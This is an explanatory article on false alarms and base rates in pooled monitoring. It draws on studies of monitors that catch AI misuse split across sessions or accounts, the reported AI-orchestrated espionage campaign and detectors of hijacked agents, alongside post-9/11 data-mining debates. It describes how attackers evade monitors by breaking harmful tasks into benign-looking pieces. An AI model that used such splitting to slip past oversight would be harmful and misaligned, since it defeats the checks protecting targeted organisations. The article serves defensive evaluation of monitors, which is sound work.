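# False alarms and base rates in detecting dangerous combinations of activity across domains

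## What pooled monitoring is and how detectors are scored

Pooled monitoring joins records from several domains, sessions or accounts and scores them together, instead of scoring each record on its own. A domain is an area of activity with its own records and, usually, its own people watching them, such as payments, building access, laboratory orders or conversations with an AI system. Pooled monitoring is meant to find dangerous combinations, which are sets of activities across domains that together serve a harmful plan, although each looks acceptable alone. Joining records can expose plans that separate monitors miss. But such plans are rare, and harmless people produce odd combinations of activity all the time, so pooling can also produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle.

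### How a plan can look harmless in every record

An employee can defraud a company through steps that each look routine. The employee registers a new supplier, which is ordinary work in purchasing, and later changes the supplier's bank details, which the accounts department does every day. A week after that, the employee approves an invoice. Each step adds one ordinary entry to a different log, so only someone who compares the logs will notice that the same person created the supplier, chose where its money goes and authorised the payment.

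Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) define this formally in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. An attacker splits a harmful task into a series of requests, and the split works if the requests together produce the harmful outcome but no single request does. The definition concerns requests to one AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools), but it also applies to activities in different domains. It explains why reading each record more closely does not solve the problem, because the harmful plan is a property of the set and an ordinary record contains no sign of it. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks hundreds of reasonable questions about a company. Together, the answers reconstruct its organisation chart and the layout of its databases, but only the person who asked has the assembled result.

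*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a real case in which attackers used Claude Code, the AI company's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The attackers' software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of the AI model. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

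The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the record of a December 2025 hearing, adds detail on how the campaign was discovered. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified that the work ran across many accounts and that its parts often seemed benign but formed a malicious pattern together. One of Anthropic's automated systems triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them.

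Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) say in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. That fairly describes the investigation, but it may not describe the first alert. Anthropic attributes that alert to the sustained nature of the attack, and sustained activity could have been visible within a single account. The case is therefore good evidence that joining sessions revealed the plan and its extent, but weaker evidence that a pooled score alone would have raised the alarm. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that the campaign's method of running attacks through AI agents had since spread to every class of actor it investigated.

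### From separate monitors to a pooled one

Usually each domain has its own monitor, which scores that domain's records and sends alerts to its own reviewers, who know the domain well. No records have to leave the department that keeps them. This works when the harm is contained in one record. Brown and colleagues used a standard monitor, a language model that scores one transcript at a time. It found essentially all attacks contained in a single conversation while wrongly flagging about one harmless session in twenty. But it caught attacks that the researchers had split across accounts only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

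Making each monitor more sensitive would not solve this problem, because the individual steps of a split plan are also things that harmless people do. A purchasing monitor sensitive enough to flag the fraudulent supplier would also flag every new supplier.

A pooled monitor instead joins records that might belong together, scores them as a group, raises an alert if the score is high enough, and passes the alert to a reviewer. Designs differ mostly in how they join the records. In the system that Brown and colleagues built, a standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score, and software groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. When the scores of the most suspicious requests in a group add up to reach a threshold, a second language model reads those requests together and decides whether they form one attack. In *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), experts list in advance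 the components that each kind of attack requires. The software tracks which of these components each user has obtained across sessions and raises an alert when they make up a set fraction of any attack's list. These alerts are easy to explain to a reviewer, but the method can find only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components.

Pooling more material does not by itself improve detection. Azarafrooz tested a monitor that gave one language model the full log of all sessions in order. The first test used attacks diluted by other traffic, and the second used attacks rewritten to be visible only across sessions. In the second test, this monitor lost about half of its detections, as did a monitor that judged one session at a time. A version that kept only the 50 most telling fragments performed well in both tests. The result provides little evidence about the size of the effect,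 because each test had only 54 scenarios and the study used first-draft prompts and models from a single company. But it suggests that a pooled monitor has to select the relevant material from what it collects.

Anyone who builds a pooled monitor must also define a case, the unit that the monitor scores. Isak and Dressman count everything done under one user ID as a case. Other designers might choose a conversation, a household or a group of linked accounts. Error rates mean little unless the reader knows which unit was used. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 26% of users who each have 30 harmless conversations in a week.

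In an invented example, an organisation pools the records of each actor (a person, an account, or several accounts that it can link) over one week. Each actor's pooled activity for that week is one case. There are 1,000,000 cases a week, and on average one is dangerous, so some weeks have none and others have two or three. The organisation's review capacity, the number of alerts its reviewers can examine properly, is 200 a week. These numbers do not describe any actual service, and nobody knows the true frequency of most kinds of dangerous combination.

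### Four outcomes and four measures

Every case is either dangerous or harmless, and the monitor either raises an alert or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. An alert on a dangerous case is a true alert, and an alert on a harmless one is a false alert. Silence on a dangerous case is a miss. Silence on a harmless case is correct silence, which goes unseen and is by far the most common outcome in any sensible system.

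Four measures describe how these outcomes divide up, and most of the confusion about them comes from forgetting what each is a share of.

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly dangerous. In the running example it is one in a million.
- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that raise an alert. Researchers in machine learning use the word recall for the same quantity.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert. Medical writers more often give its complement, specificity: a false positive rate of 1% is a specificity of 99%.
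- Precision is the share of alerts that are true. Its medical name is positive predictive value.

Isak and Dressman tested their detectors on a balanced set of 336 scenarios, and the percentages they report fit a split of exactly 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. If that was the split, a detector that judged every session separately found 75 attacks and missed 93, with 3 false alerts, for a sensitivity of 44.6% and a precision of 96.2%. The pooled detector found 126 attacks and missed 42, with 6 false alerts, for a sensitivity of 75.0% and a precision of about 95%. Pooling thus added 51 detections and only 3 false alerts, which looks like an excellent tradeoff.

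It looks that way partly because half of the scenarios were attacks. The false positive rate doubled, from 1.8% to 3.6%, but with only 168 harmless scenarios, this barely affected the precision. In real traffic, harmless cases vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so most alerts may be false even from a good detector. Sensitivity and the false positive rate can carry over from a test to real use if the test cases resemble real ones, because each is measured within a single group, either dangerous or harmless cases. Precision does not carry over because it depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. Pramod and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks, where misuse is common by design, so they report sensitivity at a fixed limit on the false positive rate.

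A detector's false positive rate can be misleadingly low if it is measured on harmless cases that nobody would mistake for an attack. Azarafrooz therefore counts false alarms separately for plainly harmless traffic and for harmless traffic that realistically resembles an attack. The look-alikes matter more for pooled monitoring because they are the cases most likely to reach a reviewer.

### Moving the threshold

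A detector usually produces a score rather than a plain yes or no, and the operator chooses an alert threshold at or above which a case goes to review. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* explains that when a high reading counts as positive in a medical test, raising the threshold produces fewer positives, and those that remain are more likely to be right. Specificity rises, but sensitivity falls because some true positives become misses.

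The cause is that the scores of harmless and dangerous cases overlap. Suppose that in the running example the scores of harmless cases form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of dangerous cases form an equally wide curve around 3.61 (chosen so that sensitivity is 90% when the false positive rate is 1%). The curves are far apart, but a few harmless cases still score higher than many dangerous ones, so no threshold separates the two groups completely. The table shows four possible thresholds, and its figures are illustrative, like the rest of the example.

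| Alert threshold | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 99% | 1% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 46% | 54% |

Each step down the table cuts false alerts to a tenth but lowers sensitivity by more than the step before. Sensitivity falls by 9 percentage points between 10% and 1%, and by 24 between 0.1% and 0.01%, where the detector misses more dangerous cases than it finds.

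A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false positive rate, with one point for every possible threshold. The four rows of the table are four points on one such curve. If a detector's scores carry no information, its curve follows the diagonal, because it flags dangerous and harmless cases at equal rates. A useful detector's curve climbs steeply at the left-hand edge, where the false positive rate is low. Changing the threshold only moves the operator along the curve, while raising the curve requires better evidence or a better way of combining it, which pooling is supposed to provide.

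A fair comparison between pooled and separate monitoring therefore holds the false positive rate equal and measures how much harmful activity each detector finds. Brown and colleagues did this with simulated traffic that contained 100 times as many benign conversations as harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the pooled monitor found 65.8% of the attack campaigns and the best standard monitor found 55%. This gain is useful but much smaller than the one in the balanced test by Isak and Dressman. The detection rate counts campaigns, each treated as found if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, while the false positive rate counts benign conversations.

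The point on the curve at which an organisation can operate depends partly on how many cases its reviewers can examine. Pramod and colleagues treat the threshold as a setting to match to that capacity. In the running example, reviewers can examine one case in 5,000, which confines the organisation to the far left of the curve, below the 0.1% false positive rate in the table. The curve alone does not determine how much an alert is worth. *Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance*, a study of systems that watch for disease outbreaks, presents an ROC curve for detecting West Nile virus from neurological symptoms. This curve shows the sensitivity and specificity at each action threshold, but not the probability that an alarm corresponds to a real outbreak, which also depends on how likely an outbreak was before the alarm.

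## Base rates and what an alert is worth

The probability that an alert is correct depends on both the base rate and the detector. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines the two. Counting alerts is enough to derive the theorem.

### Bayes' theorem for alerts

Suppose a monitor scores N cases, of which a share b is dangerous. With sensitivity s and false positive rate f, it raises N × b × s true alerts and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, so N cancels out:

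precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

In the running example, b is one in a million. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would be better than the bell-curve detector, which finds only 70% of dangerous cases at the same false positive rate. In an average week, it would still raise about 1,000 false alerts and 0.9 true ones. Its precision would be about 0.09%, or one true alert in roughly 1,100, and the reviewers have time for only a fifth of the alerts.

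A second form of the theorem uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. After an alert, the probability that the case is dangerous is b × s divided by the overall probability of an alert. The probability that it is harmless is (1 − b) × f divided by the same number. Dividing the first by the second removes the shared term and leaves b / (1 − b) multiplied by s / f:

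posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

An alert multiplies the odds of danger by its likelihood ratio, s / f, which here is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. That is strong evidence by most standards. But the odds before the alert (the prior odds) were 1 to 999,999, so the odds after it (the posterior odds) are only about 1 to 1,111.

The odds form also gives the likelihood ratio a detector would need. A precision of 10% means posterior odds of 1 to 9, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 111,000. The table holds sensitivity at 90% and varies only the false positive rate.

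| False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | False alerts a week | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 8 in a million | 111,000 | 8 | 10% |
| 9 in ten million | 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 50% |

Better sensitivity cannot replace a lower false positive rate. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases the likelihood ratio by a ninth, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth multiplies it by ten. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that verify citations, shows this with measured rates. At a base rate of 2%, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flags are false alarms. A flag only roughly doubles the odds that a citation is bad, from 1:49 to 1:24. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad citations, but their precision was below 3% because they also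 flagged many good ones.

By contrast, the 90% detector is nearly always right when it raises no alert. The probability of danger then falls from one in a million to about one in ten million. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, however, because a monitor that never raised an alert would also be right in about 99.9999% of cases.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

People often neglect the base rate when they judge such probabilities by intuition, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the point to computer security. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares the argument's requirements with test results. Axelsson begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people.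 If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

Axelsson's main argument concerns a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. Its computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day, which log what users and programs did. Intruders attack twice a day, and each attack leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Axelsson took the figure of ten records from an earlier study of intrusion traces but assumed the number of attacks, since figures for real intrusions were hard to get. One security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms.

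Under these assumptions, even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are true. Raising the false alarm rate reduces that share far more. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, and at a rate of 1 in 1,000 the officer receives 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so only about 2% of alarms are true.

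Axelsson concluded that intrusion detection is limited by how well a detector suppresses false alarms, rather than by how well it recognises intrusions. An operator should therefore compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions expected, rather than with the much larger number of harmless events that could have triggered one. In published tests, two systems that flagged unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Others came close to the required rate, including the best entrant in an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA. Axelsson suspected that this evaluation used much the same harmless traffic for training and testing, which would make false alarms look rarer than they would be in real use.

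Dangerous cases are 20 times rarer in the running example than intrusions are in Axelsson's. At 90% sensitivity, a detector that met the requirement of 1 false alarm in 100,000 would have a precision of about 8% in the running example. Yet it would send only about 11 alerts a week to reviewers who can examine 200. Low precision and too many alerts are separate problems, and linking them requires a claim about how people behave. Axelsson believed that an officer who sees mostly false alarms will soon ignore all of them, even with enough time to check each one. The evidence came from studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships, because nobody had run such experiments in intrusion detection. If reviewers do stay attentive, a precision of 8% or even 1% may be acceptable where a missed plan would do far more harm than a hundred wasted reviews.

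### Estimating a rare base rate

Axelsson described the probabilities in the argument as subjective and called for measurements. Nobody has good measurements for most dangerous combinations either, so estimates of precision are uncertain too. When most alerts are false, precision is almost proportional to the base rate, so if dangerous cases are ten times rarer than the organisation assumed, its precision is about ten times lower than it expected.

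Counting alerts does not reveal the base rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of content moderation, explains why false positives dominate the error when violations are rare. A detector with sensitivity s and false positive rate f flags a share b × s + (1 − b) × f of all cases, where b is the base rate. If b is tiny, almost all of those flags are false positives. In the running example, the detector flags about 1,001 cases in a million, though only one is dangerous. The standard correction subtracts f from the flagged share and divides the result by s − f, which works only if the analyst knows f very precisely. If the true false positive rate is 0.101% and the analyst uses 0.1%, the correction gives about 12 dangerous cases in a million instead of one. Reviewing every alert would remove the false ones, but the count would still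 omit the dangerous plans that the monitor missed.

Often the count of confirmed cases is zero. That does not mean the risk is zero, a point that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits to a discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate. If each case independently has probability p of being an event, the chance of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with a count of zero is the one that makes this chance 5%:

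(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. If none of the 1,500 patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500.

The limit is easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance favours the rule for assigning a frequency to harms that appear only after a medicine goes on sale. Paradoxically, this can give a harm that nobody saw in a small trial a higher frequency than it really has.

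The trade publication SecurityBrief reported figures from March 2026 on how OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents. Over five months, the system checked tens of millions of runs, and no real run triggered an alert at the highest severity level. If there were 20 million runs, the rule of three limits the rate of such alerts to about 1.5 in ten million. The limit on the rate of dangerous runs is higher because the monitor may have missed some. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles. The rule also assumes that runs are independent, which runs by the same model on similar tasks are not, and a later model may behave differently.

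By the same rule, a tester can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below one in a million only if 3/n is no more than one in a million, which requires at least three million harmless cases without an alert. The organisation in the running example sees that many cases in three weeks, and it needs to check only those that raise alerts, since nearly every case is harmless. But the same actors return every week, so three weeks of traffic contain much less independent evidence than three million different actors would. A detector that only just meets the standard would also usually fail the test. If its true rate is 0.9 in a million, it has about a 7% chance of producing no false alerts in three million harmless cases.

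Laboratory tests are far smaller. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector that read the full text of what AI agents had done. It caught 76% of the hijacked runs and raised no false alerts on 825 harmless ones, so its false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.4%. At a base rate of one in a million, its precision could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 100%. That range applies only to cases like those in the test, because the detector relied on wording peculiar to the benchmark. On a second benchmark, it did no better than chance at ranking hijacked runs above harmless ones.

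### Choosing the unit

All these rates depend on what counts as one case. Axelsson set the unit at ten audit records and admitted he had "somewhat skirted the issue". In that network, a false alarm rate of one per 100,000 produces one false alarm a day if the unit is a ten-record event, and ten a day if it is a single record. If the officer treats all alarms from one intrusion as a single alert, the precision of a detector that misses nothing falls from two in three to two in twelve.

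The effect can be much larger in pooled monitoring. Suppose each actor in the running example sends 1,000 messages a week, in 50 sessions of 20. The week's one dangerous plan consists of ten messages, two in each of five sessions. The monitor rereads the actor's records whenever a message arrives. It flags the new message with a probability of 21% if the message belongs to the plan and one in a million if it is harmless. A session, actor or group raises an alert if any of its messages does. If the monitor's errors are independent, its rates look like this:

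| Unit | Cases a week | Dangerous cases | False positive rate | Sensitivity | False alerts a week | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 1 billion | 10 | 0.0001% | 21% | 1,000 | 0.21% |
| Session | 50 million | 5 | 0.002% | 37% | 1,000 | 0.18% |
| Actor | 1 million | 1 | 0.1% | 90% | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| Group of ten actors | 100,000 | 1 | 1% | 90% | 1,000 | 0.09% |

The false positive rate differs by a factor of 10,000 between the first row and the last, but reviewers receive about 1,000 false alerts in every row. A seller could truthfully advertise one error in a million messages, so the expected number of false alerts a week is a safer figure for comparing detectors. In practice, errors cluster because one unusual but harmless actor may set off many alerts, which a larger unit of analysis merges into one.

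The base rate must use the same unit as the error rates. *HALLMARK* points out that published counts are of papers with bad citations, such as 53 of 4,841 at the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. A tool that checks single citations needs the share of citations that are bad, which is well below the share of papers that contain bad citations. The campaign and conversation rates that Brown and colleagues reported would also need a common unit before anyone could use them in Bayes' theorem.

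Larger units also show more of a plan, which helps because signs of risk can be spread across messages, as OpenAI notes of ChatGPT conversations. But each alert on a larger unit gives the reviewer more to read, and long records create more chances for error. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that judges an agent's actions one by one and flags the whole run if any action looks wrong. Using an open model, it caught 90% of hijacked runs on one benchmark but also flagged 17% of harmless ones. A pooled monitor that tests many combinations at once gives each harmless case even more chances to be flagged.

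### From balanced benchmarks to real traffic

In the eleven detector evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests monitors on plans whose early steps look acceptable individually. In one plan, someone publishes university admission criteria, revises the scoring weights and discusses which applicants suit which staff, to prepare to favour chosen candidates. The benchmark contains 1,000 sequences in matched ethical and unethical versions, and the monitor receives only the steps before the first openly unethical one. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. On a balanced test set, a monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.667. The small model Qwen3-0.6B, without its reasoning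 mode, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas.

*PreAct-Bench* also uses Bayes' theorem to recalculate precision for a base rate of 8%. Excluding the model that generated the test data, Google's Gemma3-27B had the best F1, 0.839. It missed 14% of the unethical sequences, but at a base rate of 8% its precision is 35%, so about two thirds of its alerts would be false. Those figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 14%, which would give the same detector a precision of about 86% on balanced data.

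F1 can also rank detectors in the wrong order. GPT-5.4's F1 of 0.815 was lower than Gemma3-27B's, but its precision at the 8% base rate was 100%. As *HALLMARK* observes, precision ranks detectors the same way at every base rate, because the ranking depends only on their likelihood ratios. F1 also rewards sensitivity, so its ranking can change with the base rate. None of the seven models in the main comparison of *PreAct-Bench* had both a precision of at least 70% at the 8% base rate and a miss rate of 25% or less, though newer models may do better.

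The 8% figure comes from research on malicious queries to chatbots, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that it is only a proxy for how often AI systems misbehave. It is 4,000 times Axelsson's base rate and 80,000 times the running example's rate of one dangerous case in a million. At the running example's rate, a detector with Gemma3-27B's error rates would raise about 140,000 false alerts a week, and roughly one alert in 160,000 would be true. GPT-5.4 raised no false alerts on the test's roughly 500 ethical sequences, but that is too few to show that it would be reliable at this base rate. By the rule of three, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 false alerts a week.

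The choice of harmless cases also affects precision. Abbasi and colleagues measured this with a detector that scored a random hijacked run above a random harmless one 88% of the time. At a base rate of 2%, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At a base rate of 0.1%, it was 0.4%. The 7.6% figure came from a mix of ordinary harmless runs and harder ones that the detector was more likely to mistake for attacks. With only the ordinary runs, precision rose to 11.7%, and with only the hard ones it fell to 3.9%. To predict its own precision, an organisation therefore has to measure false positives on its own traffic, including its most unusual harmless cases.

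## The number of possible combinations and ways to narrow it

An organisation that does not know what a dangerous combination looks like has an enormous number of candidates to examine. Suppose the organisation in the running example sorts everything actors do into 1,000 types of activity, such as opening an account or ordering a particular chemical. Ignoring order, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible pairs, about 166 million triples and about 41 billion quadruples. Considering only combinations that cross domains barely helps, because if the types divide evenly among ten domains, about half of all quadruples draw each activity from a different domain.

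### Why a new combination is weak evidence

Suppose also that each type of activity occurs in 1% of the million weekly cases, independently of the others. The average actor then does ten types of activity in a week.

| Size of combination | Possible combinations | Cases a week that contain a given one | Combinations in a case, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 499,500 | 100 | 50 |
| Triple | 166 million | 1 | 166 |
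| Quadruple | 41 billion | 0.01 | 414 |

A given quadruple turns up about once in 100 weeks. A case contains about 400 quadruples on average, and each has a 99% chance of appearing in no other case that week. Nearly every harmless actor therefore does some combination of four things that nobody else does that week, and an analyst who sees one of these combinations may think it remarkable. Keeping longer records would reduce the problem only slowly. Even with a year of records to compare against, about 60% of the quadruples in a new case would never have occurred before.

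Novelty has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because a dangerous case almost certainly contains a new quadruple, but so do about 99% of harmless ones. Comparing observed with expected counts can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. For example, a quadruple that occurs once when chance predicts 0.01 occurrences is 100 times as frequent as expected. Analysts who rank combinations by such ratios therefore often apply shrinkage to small counts.

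Real activities are not independent. People who book flights also book hotels, so some combinations are far more common than the table suggests. Many activities are also much rarer than 1%, and combinations that include them are rarer still. The general problem does not depend on the invented figures. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) explains that the more characteristics an analyst considers together, the more likely a person is to look unusual. People travel to new places, withdraw more money than before and call people they have never called. Someone whose travel, spending and calls are each fairly ordinary may still have a combination of the three that nobody else shares.

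Mistakes in joining records add combinations that nobody performed. The National Research Council warns that agencies often link records wrongly, for example because two people share a name or a database contains a misspelling. If a monitor merges two actors who each did ten types of activity, with no types in common, the merged case contains 4,845 combinations of four types, and 4,425 of them mix the activities of both people.

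### Correcting for many tests

An analyst can test whether any combination occurs more often than chance predicts, instead of looking for new combinations. The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one if the activities are unrelated. If each test has a 0.1% chance of reporting an unrelated combination, the organisation should expect about 500 chance findings among pairs, 166,000 among triples and 41 million among quadruples. A much stricter rule, which reports only quadruples that occur at least twice in a week, also fails. A given quadruple has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of meeting that rule, but there are 41 billion quadruples, so about 2 million would meet it by chance alone.

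The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false finding at or below 5% across m tests, the analyst reports only findings with p-values of 0.05 / m or less. The chance that at least one test gives a false finding cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, which is at most m × 0.05 / m = 0.05. This holds even if the tests are related, as tests of overlapping combinations are.

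Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict procedure in 1995. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among everything the analyst reports (counted as zero when the analyst reports nothing). For a chosen rate q, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank i the limit q × i / m.
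3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Report that finding and every finding with a smaller p-value.

With ten tests, a Bonferroni error rate of 5% and a false discovery rate of 5%, the limits look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Both |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Both |
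| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Neither |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 | Neither |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.035 | Neither |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.005 | 0.040 | Neither |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.005 | 0.045 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.005 | 0.050 | Neither |

Without correction, an analyst using a limit of 0.05 would report six findings. Bonferroni leaves two and Benjamini–Hochberg leaves four. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the finding at rank 3 misses its own limit, but the analyst still reports it because the finding at rank 4 passes.

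A false discovery rate of 5% corresponds to a precision of about 95%, so the procedure lets analysts aim for a chosen precision without knowing the base rate. Its guarantee covers independent tests but only some kinds of related ones. The procedure is most useful when there are many true findings, because each one moves the analyst to a higher rank with a more generous limit. When there is only one true finding, its limit is usually the rank 1 limit of q / m, the same as Bonferroni's.

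For quadruples, that limit is about one in a trillion. Five actors would have to share the same quadruple in one week to reach it, but the running example has only one dangerous case a week on average. Pairs have a looser limit, but chance already produces about 100 cases of each pair. A pair would need more than 150 cases to stand out, and one dangerous case adds only one. Frequency tests suit harms that recur, because a plan that someone carries out once barely changes the counts.

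Testing cases instead of combinations reduces the number of tests to a million, but controlling the false discovery rate at 5% would still produce no alerts in most weeks. With the bell-curve detector described earlier, the first case needs a score of about 5.3 to qualify, and a dangerous case scores that high only about 4% of the time. An organisation whose reviewers can examine 200 alerts would do better to review the 200 highest scores, because it does not need 95% of its alerts to be true.

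### Following leads or searching for patterns

US officials faced this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when several agencies considered searching large databases for signs of terrorist plots. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, supported following links from known suspects but opposed searching everyone's records for patterns that might predict terrorism, which they called predictive data mining. Jeff Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

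Jonas and Harper's main objection was that there are too few plots to learn from. Retailers can study millions of purchases, and banks see many thousands of card frauds a year. Major terrorist attacks happened once or twice every few years, and each differed from the last in its planning and execution. With so few examples, an analyst might look for anything unusual, but everyone is unusual in some way. They thought looking for unusual behavior could be worse than searching at random, because terrorists could try to behave as normally as possible.

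Jonas and Harper illustrated the problem with a list that Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, made soon after the September 11 attacks. Asher searched for people in America with characteristics that might suggest ties to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion, and eventually named 1,200 people. Five were hijackers. Jonas and Harper objected that more than 99% of the names were wrong, which is a weak objection by itself. There were 19 hijackers in a population of nearly 300 million, so hijackers were about 66,000 times as common on the list as in the population, and investigators could check 1,200 people. Jonas and Harper's stronger objection was that Asher made the list after the attacks, when the attackers and their methods were known, so it provides no evidence that the same search would have worked beforehand.

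Investigators might have uncovered the September 11 plot by following leads from known suspects. The CIA knew that two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had attended a terrorist planning meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. Al-Hazmi was later listed in the San Diego telephone directory. Other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers, payment cards or frequent-flyer numbers, so finding one person could have led to several more. But in August 2001 the FBI treated the search for al-Mihdhar as routine and assigned it to a single agent, who had 30 days to open a case. The 9/11 Commission concluded that finding and detaining the two men could have derailed the plot.

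This argument also benefits from hindsight. Investigators had many leads, and it was not obvious at the time which one mattered most. Jonas had acknowledged in a March 2006 blog post that when a government has too many people to investigate, data mining can help it decide whom to investigate first. Taipale (2007) quotes the post in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*.

The National Research Council largely agreed with the critics. It concluded that automatically identifying terrorists by searching for anomalies was neither feasible nor desirable, because the false leads would exhaust investigators. It expected pattern searches to work well where there were many labelled examples, as in airport baggage screening, and was certain that following links from known suspects would help. It expected little benefit when analysts had neither examples nor a lead, but thought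 they could usefully search for patterns they already had reason to fear.

The National Research Council described a failed search for terrorists in Germany after the 2001 attacks. Authorities collected data on about 8.3 million people and looked for men aged 18 to 40 who, like the known attackers, were Muslim, were or had been students and came from certain countries. About 32,000 entries matched. Comparing them with a list of people who had relevant skills or access, such as pilots and workers at nuclear plants, left 1,689. After a year of investigation, police had not identified any terrorists among them, perhaps because there were none to find. Police also arrested seven suspected members of a Hamburg terrorist cell, but none of them fitted the profile, so the search missed the kind of people it was looking for as well as producing false alerts.

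### What defenders of pattern search replied

Taipale, who directed a research centre on technology and security policy, answered Jonas and Harper in testimony to the US Senate in January 2007. Taipale argued that attacks are rare but the activities that precede them are not. Identity theft, weapons purchases and the use of front businesses occur often enough for analysts to learn what each looks like, and a system can then search for people involved in several of them. Analysts can also study terrorists' own training material and devise plausible plots to search for. This is a good answer to the claim that there is nothing to learn from, but it provides patterns only for the parts of a plot. Most combinations of those parts will still belong to ordinary criminals or to people who pose no danger.

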